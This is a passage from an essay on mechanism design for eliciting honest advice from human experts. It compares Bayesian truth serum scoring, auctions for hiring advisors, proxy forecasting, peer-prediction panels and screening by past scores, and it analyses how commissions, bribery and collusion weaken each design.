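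About 95% of the time, at least one of the ten has unfavourable evidence. The client therefore rejects nearly every plan and earns only $8,000 on average, although everyone is honest. She would earn $25,000 by adopting every plan without advice. The robust truth serum reverses the bias. People with favourable evidence score 1.47 points on average and those with unfavourable evidence score 1.42, so supporters of the plan win and the client adopts almost every plan.

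She can avoid this by holding the auction before candidates read the file. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014), a client uses a second-price auction to choose an expert and set the contract terms. The winner can't resign, and the client hires nobody if all the bids are below a reserve. Candidates who can learn more with less effort have a reason to bid more.

The payment must still make reading the file worthwhile. Under the original BTS, reading it improves an advisor's total score by about 0.075 points, so the client would have to pay at least $1,330 per point to cover $100 of the winner's time. She could add a flat fee to protect the winner from losses. If the candidates are similar, the fee costs her little, because they raise their bids by the same amount.

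A more serious weakness is that the panel may not know what the winner discovers. Suppose the winner learns that an otherwise attractive plan is illegal, while the panel has looked only at its commercial prospects. She expects 80% of the panel to say yes. Her honest "no" would score about 0.70 points less than a false "yes", so at $250 per point she would lose about $175 by warning the client. Srinivasan and Morgenstern's guarantee is similarly limited to the questions that all three reviewers have examined.

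The auction also makes outside interests more dangerous. If the client always follows the winner, a candidate with a $10,000 commission has full control of the decision. The client would have to pay about $50,000 per point to make her honest. A client who knows about the commission can deduct it from the payment, as Boutilier proposes, or exclude her.

It may be safer to have advisors forecast something else that the client can observe. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes mechanisms that ask experts to forecast an observable substitute for the consequences of each action. For example, advisors could predict the result of a small trial that the client will run whatever she decides, so her decision doesn't affect which forecasts she can score.

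Another option, building on Braz and colleagues' suggestion, is for the client to ask a panel whether the plan succeeded after she has acted on it. She could pay the panel's members by peer prediction and use their judgement to set the winner's payment. The winner would again have a reason to want a good decision, but only as far as the panel could recognise one. The winner would also have a reason to bribe the panel's members.

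### Screening candidates by past scores

A third design uses meta-questions before the auction. The client asks candidates about a series of earlier plans, adds up their BTS scores, and lets only the highest scorers bid for a share in the next decision. The auction then works as usual, and the winner's pay doesn't depend on any meta-question.

Some of the benefit would come from having fewer bidders. If the client picked three of the ten candidates at random, her average earnings would rise from $25,000 to about $31,000, because a smaller group is more likely to contain no one who finds favourable evidence for a bad plan. To show that the scores themselves helped, the client would have to earn more than she would by picking at random.

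The auction already screens out some uninformed candidates, since a candidate who hasn't read the file values the share less than one who has favourable evidence. Past scores are more useful for screening out people who are confident but badly informed. But they don't show whether a candidate with an excellent record has just accepted a commission.

Reliable screening takes dozens of questions. All the candidates must answer them before most know whether they will be allowed to bid, so the client may have to pay them for their time. Newcomers have no record, and requiring one could exclude the best of them.

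The selection rule also affects honesty. If only the top three candidates can bid, each cares about her rank, and one near the cutoff may take risks that she wouldn't take if the client paid for each point. Colluders who outscore their honest rivals could fill all three places and agree to bid almost nothing. With a 1% share, this costs the client only a few hundred dollars, but it also leaves the client with an advisor who cheated to get the job.

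The *PeerBTS* simulations suggest a modest role for such scores. Even at settings chosen to produce a large difference, accurate predictors received only about 20% more of the reward than poor ones. The more places Lyon and colleagues awarded by score, the fewer of the best applicants they selected, so they recommend awarding most places on quality. They did find useful differences among the 60 reviewers at a real workshop. A third predicted papers' average review scores to within 0.25 points on a five-point scale, while the average error was 0.69. But the workshop didn't reward reviewers for these predictions, so it can't show whether they would remain honest if their own chances depended on what they predicted.
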